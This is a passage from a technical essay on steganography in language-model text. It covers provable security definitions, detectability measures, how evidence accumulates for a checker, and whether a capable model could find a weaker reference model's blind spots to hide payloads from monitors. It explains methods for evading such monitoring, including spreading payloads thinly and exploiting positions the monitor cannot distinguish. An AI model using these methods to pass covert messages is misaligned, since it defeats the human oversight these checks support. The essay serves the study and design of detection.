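If the procedure accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. With three models, two of them safe, an answer always passes if all three give it a probability of 1%. If a model with a payload to send gives its chosen answer a probability of 100% and the other two give it 1%, the answer passes about 3% of the time.

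The algorithm does not need to know which models are safe. Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, where R is the number of rounds, so three rounds allow at most 2 bits. The proof replaces the algorithm with an equivalent procedure that draws R answers from only the safe models. The unsafe models can influence only which of these answers is returned, or whether none is, which leaves R + 1 possible outcomes.

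One test of the method used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would have released a hidden number a third of the time. The algorithm released none in a run of 30 prompts. With one round it gave no answer for 37% of the prompts, and with four rounds it answered all of them. This was an easy test, because the two safe sources were the same model and the third put all its probability on a single image for each prompt and key.

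Separately developed models may agree on far less. Even two safe models can give high probabilities to quite different answers. Their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so the algorithm might almost never produce a long answer. Overlap is likely to be greater for short, constrained answers such as a yes or no, a chemical formula or a well-known fact. The limit on hidden information applies to each answer separately, so at 2 bits per answer, an unsafe model could still pass on up to 2,000 bits over a thousand answers.

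## Choices the smaller model cannot tell apart

The model that gave "approved" and "rejected" equal probabilities in every committee report lacked one feature, the kind of committee that wrote the report. Nobody could tell coin flips from the committees' real decisions using only that model's scores, but a reader who recognised the committees could. Whether a payload is visible depends on the observer, so any definition of visibility has to specify one.

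Let an observer be any procedure that reads one or more texts and outputs 1 for "payload" or 0 for "no payload". The advantage of an observer A is

$$\text{Adv}(A)=\Bigl|\Pr_{x\sim s}[A(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim p}[A(x)=1]\Bigr|$$

The distributions s and p are *indistinguishable* to within ε for a class of observers if no observer in the class has an advantage greater than ε. If the class contains every possible observer, ε = 0 means perfect security. If it contains only observers that use only the reference model's likelihoods, ε can be zero even when s and p have no text in common.

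Indistinguishability is a relation between two distributions, so it differs from high entropy, which is a property of one. A secure encoder can use a position with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 without anyone noticing, even though the position has little entropy. Each digit of π carries about 3.3 bits of uncertainty for a small model that has not memorised the digits, but Böhme names π as an unsuitable place to hide a message because a warden could verify them. The sender needs the warden to be uncertain, and Böhme defines uncertainty relative to the warden. Someone who knows a secret internal state may be able to predict an output that looks random to everybody else.

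### Three even choices

A reference model can give two options a probability of 1/2 each for different reasons. In each example below, every choice scores one bit of surprisal with or without a payload, but the examples differ in which observers could detect the payload.

Suppose the capable model uses "begin" and "start" equally often, at random. A sender picks between them with a pseudorandom function, which stretches a 128-bit key into a long list of bits. Suppose also that the checker knows the message is all zeros, which makes checking as easy as possible because the list alone then determines the words. A text with 1,000 such choices could ordinarily follow any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, but the keys can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them. The divergence of s from p is therefore at least 872 bits, and a checker who could try every key would almost never be wrong. But trying 2¹²⁸ keys is far beyond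 any computer, and a larger language model would not help, because it could not feasibly learn the pattern without the key.

Suppose a proof contains the words "since n² is divisible by 12, n is divisible by", and the small model assigns equal probability to 6 and 12. Only 6 is correct, because 36 is divisible by 12 but its square root is not. If the capable model gets such steps right 99% of the time, a payload that chooses evenly between 6 and 12 supplies 2.3 bits of evidence per step, so five steps give nearly 12 bits. A short program that tries small values of n could find the mistake, so no larger language model is needed. However, "n is even" and "n is divisible by 3" would both be valid conclusions. If the payload chose between those, verifying the proof would not reveal it, and the checker would have to know how often the capable model ordinarily writes each one.

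The same applies to style. Suppose that when a sentence answers an objection from a page earlier, the capable model starts it with "However" nine times in ten and "But" once in ten. Elsewhere the proportions are reversed. If the two situations are equally common and the small model has not learned to tell them apart, it will give each word a probability of 1/2. If the payload then selects each word half the time in both situations, the pattern disappears, and each sentence adds 0.74 bits of divergence from the capable model's ordinary writing. A reference book or proof checker would not help detect this, because neither word is ever wrong. Only someone who had studied enough of the capable model's ordinary writing to learn the pattern could notice that it was missing.

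### Security against every efficient observer

The keyed choice falls under the standard computational definition of security, which Pang and Bai also use. Under this definition, no efficient checker who knows everything except the key can tell stegotext from ordinary text. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) states the definition for any source of ordinary text, and even lets the checker choose the messages to hide.

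Their simplest method hides a single bit. The sender draws an ordinary text and applies a keyed function that turns any text into 0 or 1. If the result matches the message bit, the sender transmits that text. Otherwise, the sender draws a second text and transmits it without checking. If the function were truly random, the probability of transmitting any particular text d would be

$$\tfrac12\,p(d)+\tfrac12\,p(d)=p(d)$$

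The first term covers an accepted first draw and the second covers a replacement, so s equals p. A pseudorandom function gives the same protection against efficient wardens, by the argument in Pang and Bai's proof.

The recipient applies the same function and gets the right bit 75% of the time, as long as the two draws differ. The sender therefore hides several copies of each bit, and the recipient takes the majority. With fifteen copies, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

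Hopper and colleagues prove that such security is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography*, Berndt (2017) finds that the link with cryptography is less general than people had assumed. He constructs a distribution of ordinary text on which efficient steganography at a high rate would be secure only if one-way functions did *not* exist. He also describes a method that needs no unproven assumption, but its running time grows too fast to be practical.

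Hopper and colleagues say the weak point is the supply of ordinary text. Their proofs require a perfect source that can return to the same point in a conversation and make a fresh, independent draw. People are bad at this, since someone who has just written an email will not easily write a second one as if the first had never existed, and a real warden would exploit that. A language model can do it easily, so the assumption suits a capable model that hides messages in its own output much better than it suited the human senders of 2002, when the definition first appeared.

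A payload that meets this definition is hidden from large models as well as small ones. The false proof step and the missing stylistic pattern fall well short of it, because an efficient observer with the right knowledge would detect both. To describe how well these are hidden, one needs to specify how much information a particular class of observers can extract from the text.

### Information that an observer can use

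Encrypting a text does not destroy the information in it, but it makes that information useless to anyone without the key. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, called *V-information*, where V stands for a limited class of predictors. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, set it out as follows. Let Y be what one wants to predict, X what one already has and Z an extra clue. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the average surprisal of its best predictor d:

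$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\min_{d\in V}\ \mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 d[X](Y)\bigr]$$

The V-information in the clue is the reduction in this uncertainty:

$$I_V(Z\to Y\mid X)=H_V(Y\mid X)-H_V(Y\mid X,Z)$$

The class must include predictors that ignore the clue, so a clue never makes prediction worse. Anwar and colleagues replace surprisal with any measure of success at a task. This lets them define a steganographic gap, the difference between how much a message helps those who can decode it and how much it helps those who cannot.

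In the committee example, Y is the final word of a report and Z is the rest of it. Without Z, every predictor faces one bit of uncertainty about Y. Predictors that recognise the committee can use Z to reduce this to 0.47 bits, so Z gives them 0.53 bits of V-information. Z gives none to predictors that cannot recognise the committee, although they read the same text.

Processing a text can increase its V-information, which helps the checker. If somebody labelled every report with the kind of committee that wrote it, the same small class of predictors would gain 0.53 bits. Running a proof checker before the small model reads a proof would help in the same way. Ordinary information differs in that no processing can increase it, which is the principle behind Cachin's bound on a checker's error rates.

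Another approach starts from the model's predictions. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues compare real outcomes with simulated ones drawn from a predictor's own probabilities. A predictor q passes if, for every test A in some collection,

$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(\text{context},\text{real outcome})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{context},\text{outcome drawn from }q)=1]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

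They distinguish four levels by how much access the tests have to the predictor. At the first level, a test is given only the context and the outcome. At the second, it is also given the predicted probability for that case, which makes the requirement equivalent to multicalibration, the guarantee for overlapping groups from the previous section. At the third, the test can also query the predictor on other cases, and at the fourth it has access to the predictor's code.

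A model that always gives "approved" a probability of 1/2 passes every test that cannot recognise the committees. If a sender's encrypted bits choose outcomes with the same probabilities, those choices are statistically the same as the model's simulated outcomes, so these tests cannot detect the payload either. A sender who imitates q instead of p is therefore protected against every test that q passes, but not against other tests, such as one that looks up the committee.

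### When the sender lacks knowledge

So far the checker has lacked knowledge, but a sender can also be unsure what ordinary text looks like. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies a sender who can draw samples of ordinary text but knows almost nothing else about its distribution. The adversary can know more, because people have some idea of what a reasonable email looks like.

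If the sender hides w bits in each text, the expected number of samples needed per text is at least

$$\frac{2^w}{e}\Bigl(\frac12-\rho-\varepsilon R\Bigr)$$

Here e is about 2.72, ρ is the chance that the recipient decodes the message wrongly, and ε is the adversary's advantage. R is close to 1 if only a small share of all possible texts could occur as ordinary text. For a method that almost never fails and is almost perfectly secure, hiding 20 bits in each text requires at least about 190,000 samples per text.

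The recipient's decoder assigns one of about a million messages to each text, so the sender has to keep drawing texts until one decodes to the right message. Composing a suitable text instead would save time, but the sender could not be sure that it would ever occur naturally. If one conceivable text in ten occurs naturally, an invented text has a 90% chance of exposing the sender to an adversary who knows which texts occur. Dedić and colleagues proved their bound for a family of distributions, so each method might fail on a different member. Berndt later found a single distribution on which every efficient method that exceeds a very low rate is either insecure or unreliable, though this result relies on cryptographic assumptions.

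The bound does not restrict a capable model that hides a payload in its own text, because an encoder can read the model's probabilities instead of drawing samples until one happens to fit. It would apply if a model tried to hide 20 bits in each email it wrote in one person's style, had only samples of that person's emails to work from, and faced a checker who knew the person well.

### Insecure methods that nobody detects

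By the strict definition, a method is insecure if even one well-informed adversary can detect it on one kind of ordinary text. Lískiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel, in *Security Levels in Steganography* (2015), object that this definition is a poor guide to whether a real checker would succeed. The lower bound rules out methods that are secure, reliable and efficient on every kind of text, so all practical methods count as insecure, even ones a checker might rarely catch.

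They consider a family of possible distributions of ordinary text, like those of different writers. The table below lists made-up advantages for four tests against one hiding method.

| Test | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Made for B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Made for C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| General | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Lískiewicz and colleagues define four measures, which differ in who chooses the writer and whether the checker picks the test before or after finding out who it is:

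| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | Best test on the writer easiest to check | 0.9 |
| Universal detectability | Best guaranteed result of a single test on all writers | 0.2 |
| Specific detectability | Best test for each writer, on the writer hardest to check | 0.9 |
| Average detectability | Best average result of a single test | 0.3 |

A test made for one writer averages 0.3 over the three, slightly better than the general test's 0.2. With a hundred writers and a hundred such tests, insecurity would still be 0.9, but each of those tests would average 0.009, and average detectability would fall to the general test's 0.2. A method can therefore be highly insecure even when a checker who does not know the writer has little chance of detecting it.

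To show how large the difference can be, Lískiewicz and colleagues describe a family of writers, each with a secret, random-looking list of permitted texts. The sender does not know the real writer's list. A shared key picks a member of the family at random, almost certainly the wrong one, and the sender imitates that writer perfectly. If each list contained a tenth of all texts, someone with the right list would catch the sender within three texts 99.9% of the time. Someone without it would see random-looking texts from an unknown list, just as they would from the real writer. Insecurity and specific detectability are both close to 1, but average detectability is close to 0.

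Lískiewicz and colleagues then change one detail by building the imitated writer into the method, where everyone can see it. Anyone can check whether the texts come from that writer's list, so average detectability rises almost to 1. But specific detectability drops almost to 0, because the method is undetectable on the one writer whose list it uses. The easily broken version therefore scores as the safer of the two on specific detectability, which is why they prefer the average.

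They also prove that for the keyed version, average detectability is almost the same as the family's *distinguishability*, the best advantage an efficient procedure can achieve at deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same writer. The proof replaces the encrypted payload with truly random bits. The sender's output is then an ordinary sample from the imitated writer, so detecting the sender means telling that writer from the real one. Conversely, any procedure that tells writers apart can serve as a detector. If the procedures are allowed some extra computing time, the two quantities differ only by small terms that depend on the strength of the encryption.

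With the secret lists, two writers are very hard to tell apart. A checker can compare samples taken at the same point in a conversation and look for repeats, but if each list has 2⁴⁰ texts, even 100,000 samples add only about 4 percentage points to the upper limit on the checker's advantage. The rest of the limit comes from the pseudorandom functions that generate the lists. Writers of ordinary prose are easier to distinguish, because language models learn a great deal about a writer's habits from samples. Where they can do this, the same theorem implies that a checker would catch a sender who imitated the wrong writer.

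Average detectability also depends on how common each writer is assumed to be. Lískiewicz and colleagues warn against merging all the writers into one average distribution, because quite restricted writers may together produce a uniform distribution, in which hiding messages is trivial. The committees' combined reports are an example, because a payload that picks each option equally often matches them perfectly.

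### Ordinary text is known only from samples

Most security proofs take the distribution of ordinary text as given. Böhme (2009), in *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography*, calls such text artificial because its symbols come from a distribution that someone has written down, which leaves no doubt that the description is correct. Photographs, recordings and letters are empirical because nobody has a complete description of the process that produces them, so both sender and checker must rely on samples. Böhme argues that leaving this empirical side out of the prisoners' problem makes the problem much simpler than it is.

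A language model's text is artificial to a checker who has the model, its settings and the full prompt, and can therefore compute the probability of every token. Otherwise, it is empirical. In 2010, Böhme considered program-generated cover text largely theoretical because computer-generated material would be plausible in few settings, but chatbots have since removed that obstacle.

Samples alone leave doubt even about simple facts, such as whether a phrase ever occurs in ordinary texts. In one of the four-word examples, a single appearance of the fourth word proved that a text had no payload, because the encoder never used that word. Finding a phrase that was missing from 1,000 ordinary texts would not similarly prove that a text has a payload, because a phrase that occurs in 0.3% of ordinary texts has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

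The checker may be equally unsure about the encoder. In *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, Beneš and Böhme (2024) write that a steganalyst is only as good as her knowledge of the sender's choices. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. They argue that a strict reading of this principle does not suit steganography, because publishing the original cover would make the message easy to detect.

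### How evidence adds up

When a checker does know something that the reference model does not, a modest difference at one position can become strong evidence over many. The 0.74 bits of evidence in each committee report come from a word that appears 90% of the time in ordinary text and half the time with a payload:

$$D(s\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.74\text{ bits}$$

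If the checker accepts a fixed rate of missed stegotexts, its lowest achievable false-alarm rate falls roughly as 2^(−nD) over n independent positions. For fourteen positions, nD is 10.3 bits, so the false-alarm rate is about one in a thousand.

This estimate describes the long-run trend, so for small numbers it helps to calculate the errors directly. A checker who sees 14 reports and raises an alarm if at least six have the unexpected word will accuse 0.15% of innocent senders and miss 21% of payloads. With 26 reports and a threshold of nine, the checker will accuse 0.06% of innocent senders and miss just under 4% of payloads. Both errors therefore become rare with about twice as many positions as the estimate suggests.

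A checker who gives both words a probability of 1/2 in every report learns nothing from fourteen reports or from fourteen million. Each word is equally likely under either explanation, so the odds never change. Between these extremes, the checker may recognise the committee only some of the time:

| How often the checker identifies the committee correctly | Chance that an ordinary report has the word the checker expects | Evidence per report | Reports for false alarms near 1 in 1,000 |
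|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0.74 bits | 14 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.19 bits | 53 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.019 bits | 533 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

When the checker's expectations are only slightly better than chance, the evidence from each report grows with the square of the improvement over chance, so doubling the improvement cuts the number of reports needed to about a quarter. Even a checker who is right just 60% of the time will succeed given enough reports, provided the sender keeps using the same method.

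The sender can slow this down by leaving most positions alone. Suppose only a tenth of the reports carry a payload bit, and the checker, who always recognises the committee, does not know which ones. The expected word then appears 86% of the time instead of 90%, and the evidence falls to 0.012 bits per report. The checker now needs about 860 reports, by which time the sender has transmitted 86 bits instead of 14. Böhme describes research on how senders can spread a message over many files as undetectably as possible, and on how checkers can best combine weak evidence and decide when they have enough.

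All these figures assume that the choices are independent. A writer who uses British spelling will write "colour", "centre" and "organise" throughout a text, so fifty such words may reflect only one choice. If a payload determined the spelling of the whole text, the checker would get only one position's worth of evidence from it and would need more texts to learn more.

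## Whether a more capable model can find the blind spots

A blind spot in the reference model is of no use to a sender who cannot find it. The argument that a capable model could hide messages in such places has four premises:

1. Ordinary text contains blind spots.
2. The capable model can predict where they are.
3. The intended reader can find the same places.
4. The capable model can control its word choices finely enough to use them.

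All four conditions have to hold at the same positions. Much of the argument is unnecessary when several options are equally suitable, such as eight villages that would fit the text equally well, because a secure encoder can then avoid detection even by a checker who knows p. Blind spots matter where the two models disagree, either because the reference model lacks a fact or because it cannot distinguish two kinds of context.

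### How often small and large models agree

Most measurements of agreement come from engineers trying to make large models faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model then checks them all in one step, which takes less time than writing them one by one. If the small model drafts token x with probability q(x), the system keeps it with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if p(x) is the larger of the two. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model had made too unlikely. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the resulting text has exactly the large model's distribution. The chance of keeping a drafted token is

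$$\sum_x \min\bigl(p(x),q(x)\bigr)=1-\text{total variation distance}$$

so the acceptance rate measures how much the two distributions overlap. For the choice of village, the overlap is 1. For the obscure painter's birth year, it is only 0.195, because the reference model gives the true year a probability of 0.125 and the capable model gives the seven wrong years 0.07 between them. For the committee reports, it is 0.6.

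The overlap is high at most positions. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) measured it while a 7-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model from the same family, the overlap averaged about 0.92. But at words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where the reasoning can change direction, it fell to 0.79, and with a draft model from another family it was only 0.44.

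In a blind spot, the reference model has to give roughly equal probabilities to words that the capable model gives different probabilities. Low overlap between the two models' distributions is not enough. Suppose the capable model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The overlap is only 0.2, but using a payload to select each word half the time would lower the average surprisal under the reference model from 3.0 bits to 1.7, which a two-sided test could detect.

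Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model's first choices with 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-parameter model. Given the same preceding text, the small model's first choice differed for 10.8% of the tokens (6.8% in mathematics, 10.3% in code and 20.2% in question answering). To see which differences mattered, Fu and colleagues had the large model finish the sentence after each of the two tokens, and a third model compared the results. Slightly under half of the differences, or 4.9% of all tokens, changed the meaning or logic of the sentence. The rest were variations such as "let's" and "let us". At the tokens that changed the meaning, the small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high as elsewhere, which suggests that it was often undecided there and not just wrong.

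First choices are a rough measure of agreement. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other reverses them, their first choices differ although the overlap is 0.98. Meng uses near-ties like this to explain why raising the randomness of sampling lowered agreement on first choices from 0.92 to 0.84 while the overlap hardly changed. First choices can also match when the probabilities are far apart. If a committee approves 90% of applications, a model that gives "approved" a probability of 0.51 in the committee's reports has the right first choice but misses most of the pattern.

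In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a 0.6-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems and scored each of its tokens with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The two models disagreed markedly on only about 8% of the tokens. The largest differences tended to come early, often at words that set out a plan. When the stronger model chose only those tokens, the weaker model gained most of the stronger model's reasoning ability.

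The same positions also tended to have high entropy under the weak model. This is weaker evidence for blind spots than it would otherwise be, because Shen and colleagues' main measure of disagreement is the weak model's entropy plus its divergence from the strong model. The measure therefore rises with entropy even where the two models agree perfectly, so some of the match comes from how the measure is defined.

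Other studies differ on how strongly entropy correlates with disagreement between models. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, paired a 1.1-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one and found correlations between entropy and acceptance of only −0.20 to −0.15 within each kind of task. Chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate, as would be expected if both models spread probability over the many ways a remark can continue. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) reports much stronger correlations, from −0.84 to −0.86, but these are between the averages of ten benchmarks. Averaging removes the variation between individual tokens, which a sender has to choose among. High entropy is therefore a poor sign that the models disagree at any particular position.

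A large and a small model disagree more on material that the small model has learned badly. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on the same school mathematics problems in several languages. The acceptance rate, which is how often the large model accepts the small model's tokens, differed by 13% between the best and worst languages. It was lowest in Japanese, where accuracy was also lowest. The paper also proves that if the large model's average distance from the true distribution is r_p and the small model's is r_q, the acceptance rate lies within r_p of 1 − r_q. With distances of 0.02 and 0.20, for example, it lies between 0.78 and 0.82. So when the large model is nearly right, the rejection rate is close to the small model's error.

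Blind spots in ordinary text are thus very likely, although none of these studies counts them directly. In several of the pairs, both models also came from the same family. Judging by Meng's results, a reference model from a different family may disagree with the capable model more often.

### Reading the small model to predict the large one

The experiments by Ahdritz and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model contains information about another model's uncertainty. They paired LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 30B and 65B, and also used a smaller pair of Pythia models. The main test used only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The researchers again used the large model to label these tokens. They labeled a token as missing knowledge if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and as irreducible uncertainty if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They left out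 tokens where it fell between those ranges.

The narrow range was necessary because the two models' entropies rise and fall together, so a classifier could otherwise have scored well using the small model's entropy alone. Ahdritz and colleagues also made the two groups equal in size and balanced the immediately preceding tokens between them because, for instance, any model tends to be uncertain after a full stop.

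They then trained linear probes on the middle layers of the small model, using only Wikipedia articles. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Question-and-answer forums | Small model's entropy alone, Wikipedia |
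|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The transfer to code suggests that the LLaMA probes had learned something more general than Wikipedia's vocabulary. But the task was easier than a practical one because it left out the ambiguous tokens. When Ahdritz and colleagues put them back, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

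Another method needs no training and no large model. It takes one of the small model's own guesses, such as "Sweden" for the country of a lake, and shows the model the sentence completed with that guess, followed by a marker for a new document and the unfinished sentence again. The model should be more inclined to copy the guess, which lowers its entropy, when it lacks the fact than when it knows the sentence can continue in several ways. The method tries several guesses and uses the lowest entropy. It reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B as the small model and 0.61 with LLaMA 30B. On Pythia it did little better than chance.

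All these methods use the small model to predict the large one. The argument about hidden messages depends on the reverse, a large model that can identify where a small one lacks knowledge, which Ahdritz and colleagues did not test. Their probes would be more useful to the checker, who runs the reference model and can examine its internal activity, than to a sender who cannot.

### Predicting the small model from the large one

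A capable model's entropy is a fair guide to irreducible uncertainty, because the more a model knows, the less of its remaining uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Its entropy also sets a minimum for the reference model's average surprisal on ordinary text. But how far the surprisal exceeds that minimum depends on the reference model's distribution q, which can't be determined from the capable model's entropy.

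Suppose the obscure painter had a famous contemporary whose birth year both models know equally well:

| Position | Capable model's entropy | Reference model's entropy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight suitable villages | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 |
| Famous painter's birth year | 0.56 bits | 0.56 bits | 1 |
| Obscure painter's birth year | 0.56 bits | 3 bits | 0.195 |

The capable model is equally confident about both painters, so its entropy cannot show which one the reference model has never learned about. More refined measures have the same limitation. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's knowledge uncertainty from how strongly its predictions respond to small changes in its own parameters, so applying the method to the capable model would not measure what the reference model knows.

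A sender who can run the reference model can compute q instead of predicting it. Many older models are public, so a person with a computer, or an AI agent with access to one, could realistically do this. A model that has to rely on what it knows while it writes may not be able to find the blind spots, but it might manage a rough guess. Fu and colleagues found that the small model was more likely to go wrong on rare tokens, and a capable model presumably has some idea of which names and terms are rare.

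Strong models have had modest success at predicting the behaviour of weaker ones. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a single piece of reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model and asked how likely it was to give the same answer again. They checked the forecasts against ten runs. A forecaster that started as a copy of the small model and trained on records of its behaviour was more accurate than either frontier model, and the same was true for a 2-billion-parameter model. The frontier models' greater general ability did not make up for their lack of training on the small model's behaviour, but the comparison does not show how well they would predict it with that training.

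A model can learn to predict which questions another model will answer correctly by training on records of that model's past answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict, from exam questions alone, which ones it would answer correctly. It was right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 78.2% of the time when predicting Llama's results, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the records of eight models, one of them with only 3 billion parameters, predicted their results better on average than specialists trained on one model each, partly because the same kinds of questions tend to be hard for different models.

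This is the best evidence so far that a model could learn where a weaker one lacks knowledge, though the method worked less well on new collections of questions. Predicting that the reference model will be wrong is also not enough to identify a blind spot. The reference model could get a birth year wrong because it is sure of an incorrect year or because it spreads its probability over eight years, but only in the second case does it give similar probabilities to the years a payload might select.

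Researchers disagree about whether models have special access to their own predictions. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues report that models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu asked 21 models which of two words or sentences was better and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned. Once they controlled for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out both sides. On either view, the more two models differ, the less one model's sense of its own predictions helps it predict the other, which is a problem for a sender whose reference model is much older and weaker.

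A model can also know what another mind lacks and still fail to act on that knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models playing a character could ignore speech that the character had not heard or could not understand. Most of the 11 open-weight models correctly identified what the character perceived, yet used the forbidden information in most of their replies. Most of the six proprietary models avoided using it, so strong models can do this when the story makes clear who heard what. However, a capable model looking for a reference model's blind spots is not told what was missing from that model's training data.

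The accuracy that a sender needs depends on how rare blind spots are. Suppose a thousand-token text has 50 of them, and the capable model correctly classifies 90% of the blind spots and 90% of the other positions. It would pick out 45 blind spots and 95 ordinary positions, so about two thirds of its choices would be wrong. If the sender used only the positions that the model rated most likely to be blind spots, it might find ten and make one mistake. Mistakes matter because forcing a bit at an ordinary position can add a lot of surprisal. If ten of a hundred forced choices have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 under both models, they add about 24 bits in total, nearly three times the standard deviation in the earlier example of hundred-word texts. A sender can therefore tolerate a weak predictor if it uses only the likeliest positions, but it will send much less information.

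### Whether the reader looks in the same places

The reader has to know which words carry the payload. If sender and reader are copies of the same model and have the same preceding text, they can compute the same probabilities and apply the same rule, as they do in the provably secure schemes. A reader who has not seen the sender's prompt or private reasoning will compute different probabilities. If the two agree 99% of the time on whether a word carries payload, they will agree on all of a hundred words in only 37% of texts. A single disagreement can shift every later bit by one place. Repeating parts of the message makes it more robust but shrinks the payload.

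This is harder for missing knowledge than for free choices, because the rule at a free choice can depend on p, which two copies share, while at a blind spot both copies have to make the same guess about q. They might make the same mistakes, and then the reader would at least look in the right places. But nobody seems to have measured how consistently a model judges another model's ignorance from one context to the next.

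The closest evidence concerns meaning. In one of Naphade and colleagues' tasks, a model wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model recovered the word between 91% and 99% of the time. Because the clues were meant to reveal the word, these results are weak evidence about whether two copies would independently pick the same positions in a text without obvious clues.

A reader that is a different model from the writer could rely only on habits they share. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how surprising each of 105 models' one-word answers were, given what the other models chose. For 91 of them, the average was about 2.1 bits or less, as if the other models gave each answer a probability of at least 23%. That is a lot of agreement for a free choice, but far too little to locate a hidden message reliably. A checker with access to a few models could also exploit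 these shared habits.

### Control over the choice of words

In the provably secure schemes, a separate program picks each token, and the language model only supplies probabilities. A model that hides a message without such a program can only change its own probabilities, because it does not control the random numbers that select its words. For example, it can make one of two equally likely words almost certain. If the intended word then appears 95% of the time, each word choice conveys about 0.71 bits instead of 1, because the reader cannot tell which words are errors.

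The model would also have to make its choices look random. Encrypting the message normally ensures this, but a model that can't run a program would have to do the encryption itself. Suppose it doesn't, and 60% of the payload bits are zeros. When it chooses between two equally likely words, it then picks the one that encodes a zero 60% of the time. This doesn't change the reference model's average surprisal, so the likelihood check would not detect the bias. But a checker who knew which bit each word encoded would gain an average of 0.029 bits of evidence per choice, or about 15 bits over 500 choices. Passing the likelihood check therefore takes less precision than matching p.

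Some payloads also require planning, for instance when the sender steers a biography towards a detail that the reference model does not know. Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict one of the first ten words of their own answer without writing out reasoning. Ten models got between 38% and 60% right. That is far better than guessing from a whole vocabulary, but a message that depended on predicting exact words would be unreliable. A sender that chooses one word at a time would need less planning.

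Current models can hide short messages when someone gives them a scheme, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the colours in Shportko's experiment. It is much harder to find the smaller model's blind spots, agree on them with a reader and keep the statistics of the text unchanged, all without help.

### Ability and inclination

These experiments test ability by giving a model a task and measuring how well it does, so none of them shows that a model would look for blind spots without being asked. To test that, researchers would have to give the model a reason to communicate secretly, let it choose whether to do so, and then look for messages without knowing their form in advance. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a model that hid its message well might produce the same scores as one that never tried.

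Training could also lead a model to use blind spots even if the model has no plan to deceive and can't predict where they are. In the silent-teacher experiment, reward alone led the agents to exploit the imitator. Similarly, suppose developers reward a model for text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and also for how much a second model learns from that text. Wordings that inform the second model without lowering that probability would receive more reward, so training could make them more common.

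## When the checker expects hiding in uncertain places

This problem arose in image steganography long before language models could write fluently. In a photograph, a stray dot would stand out against the sky, but a small change to foliage is hard to see among the existing variation. Some early methods therefore changed only the busiest parts of a picture. In 2004, Böhme and Andreas Westfeld showed that a checker who knew how one such method chose its positions could detect that method more accurately than they could detect one that scattered its changes at random.

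Hiding bits wherever a reference model is uncertain follows the same reasoning, and a checker can anticipate it in the same way.

### A game between sender and checker

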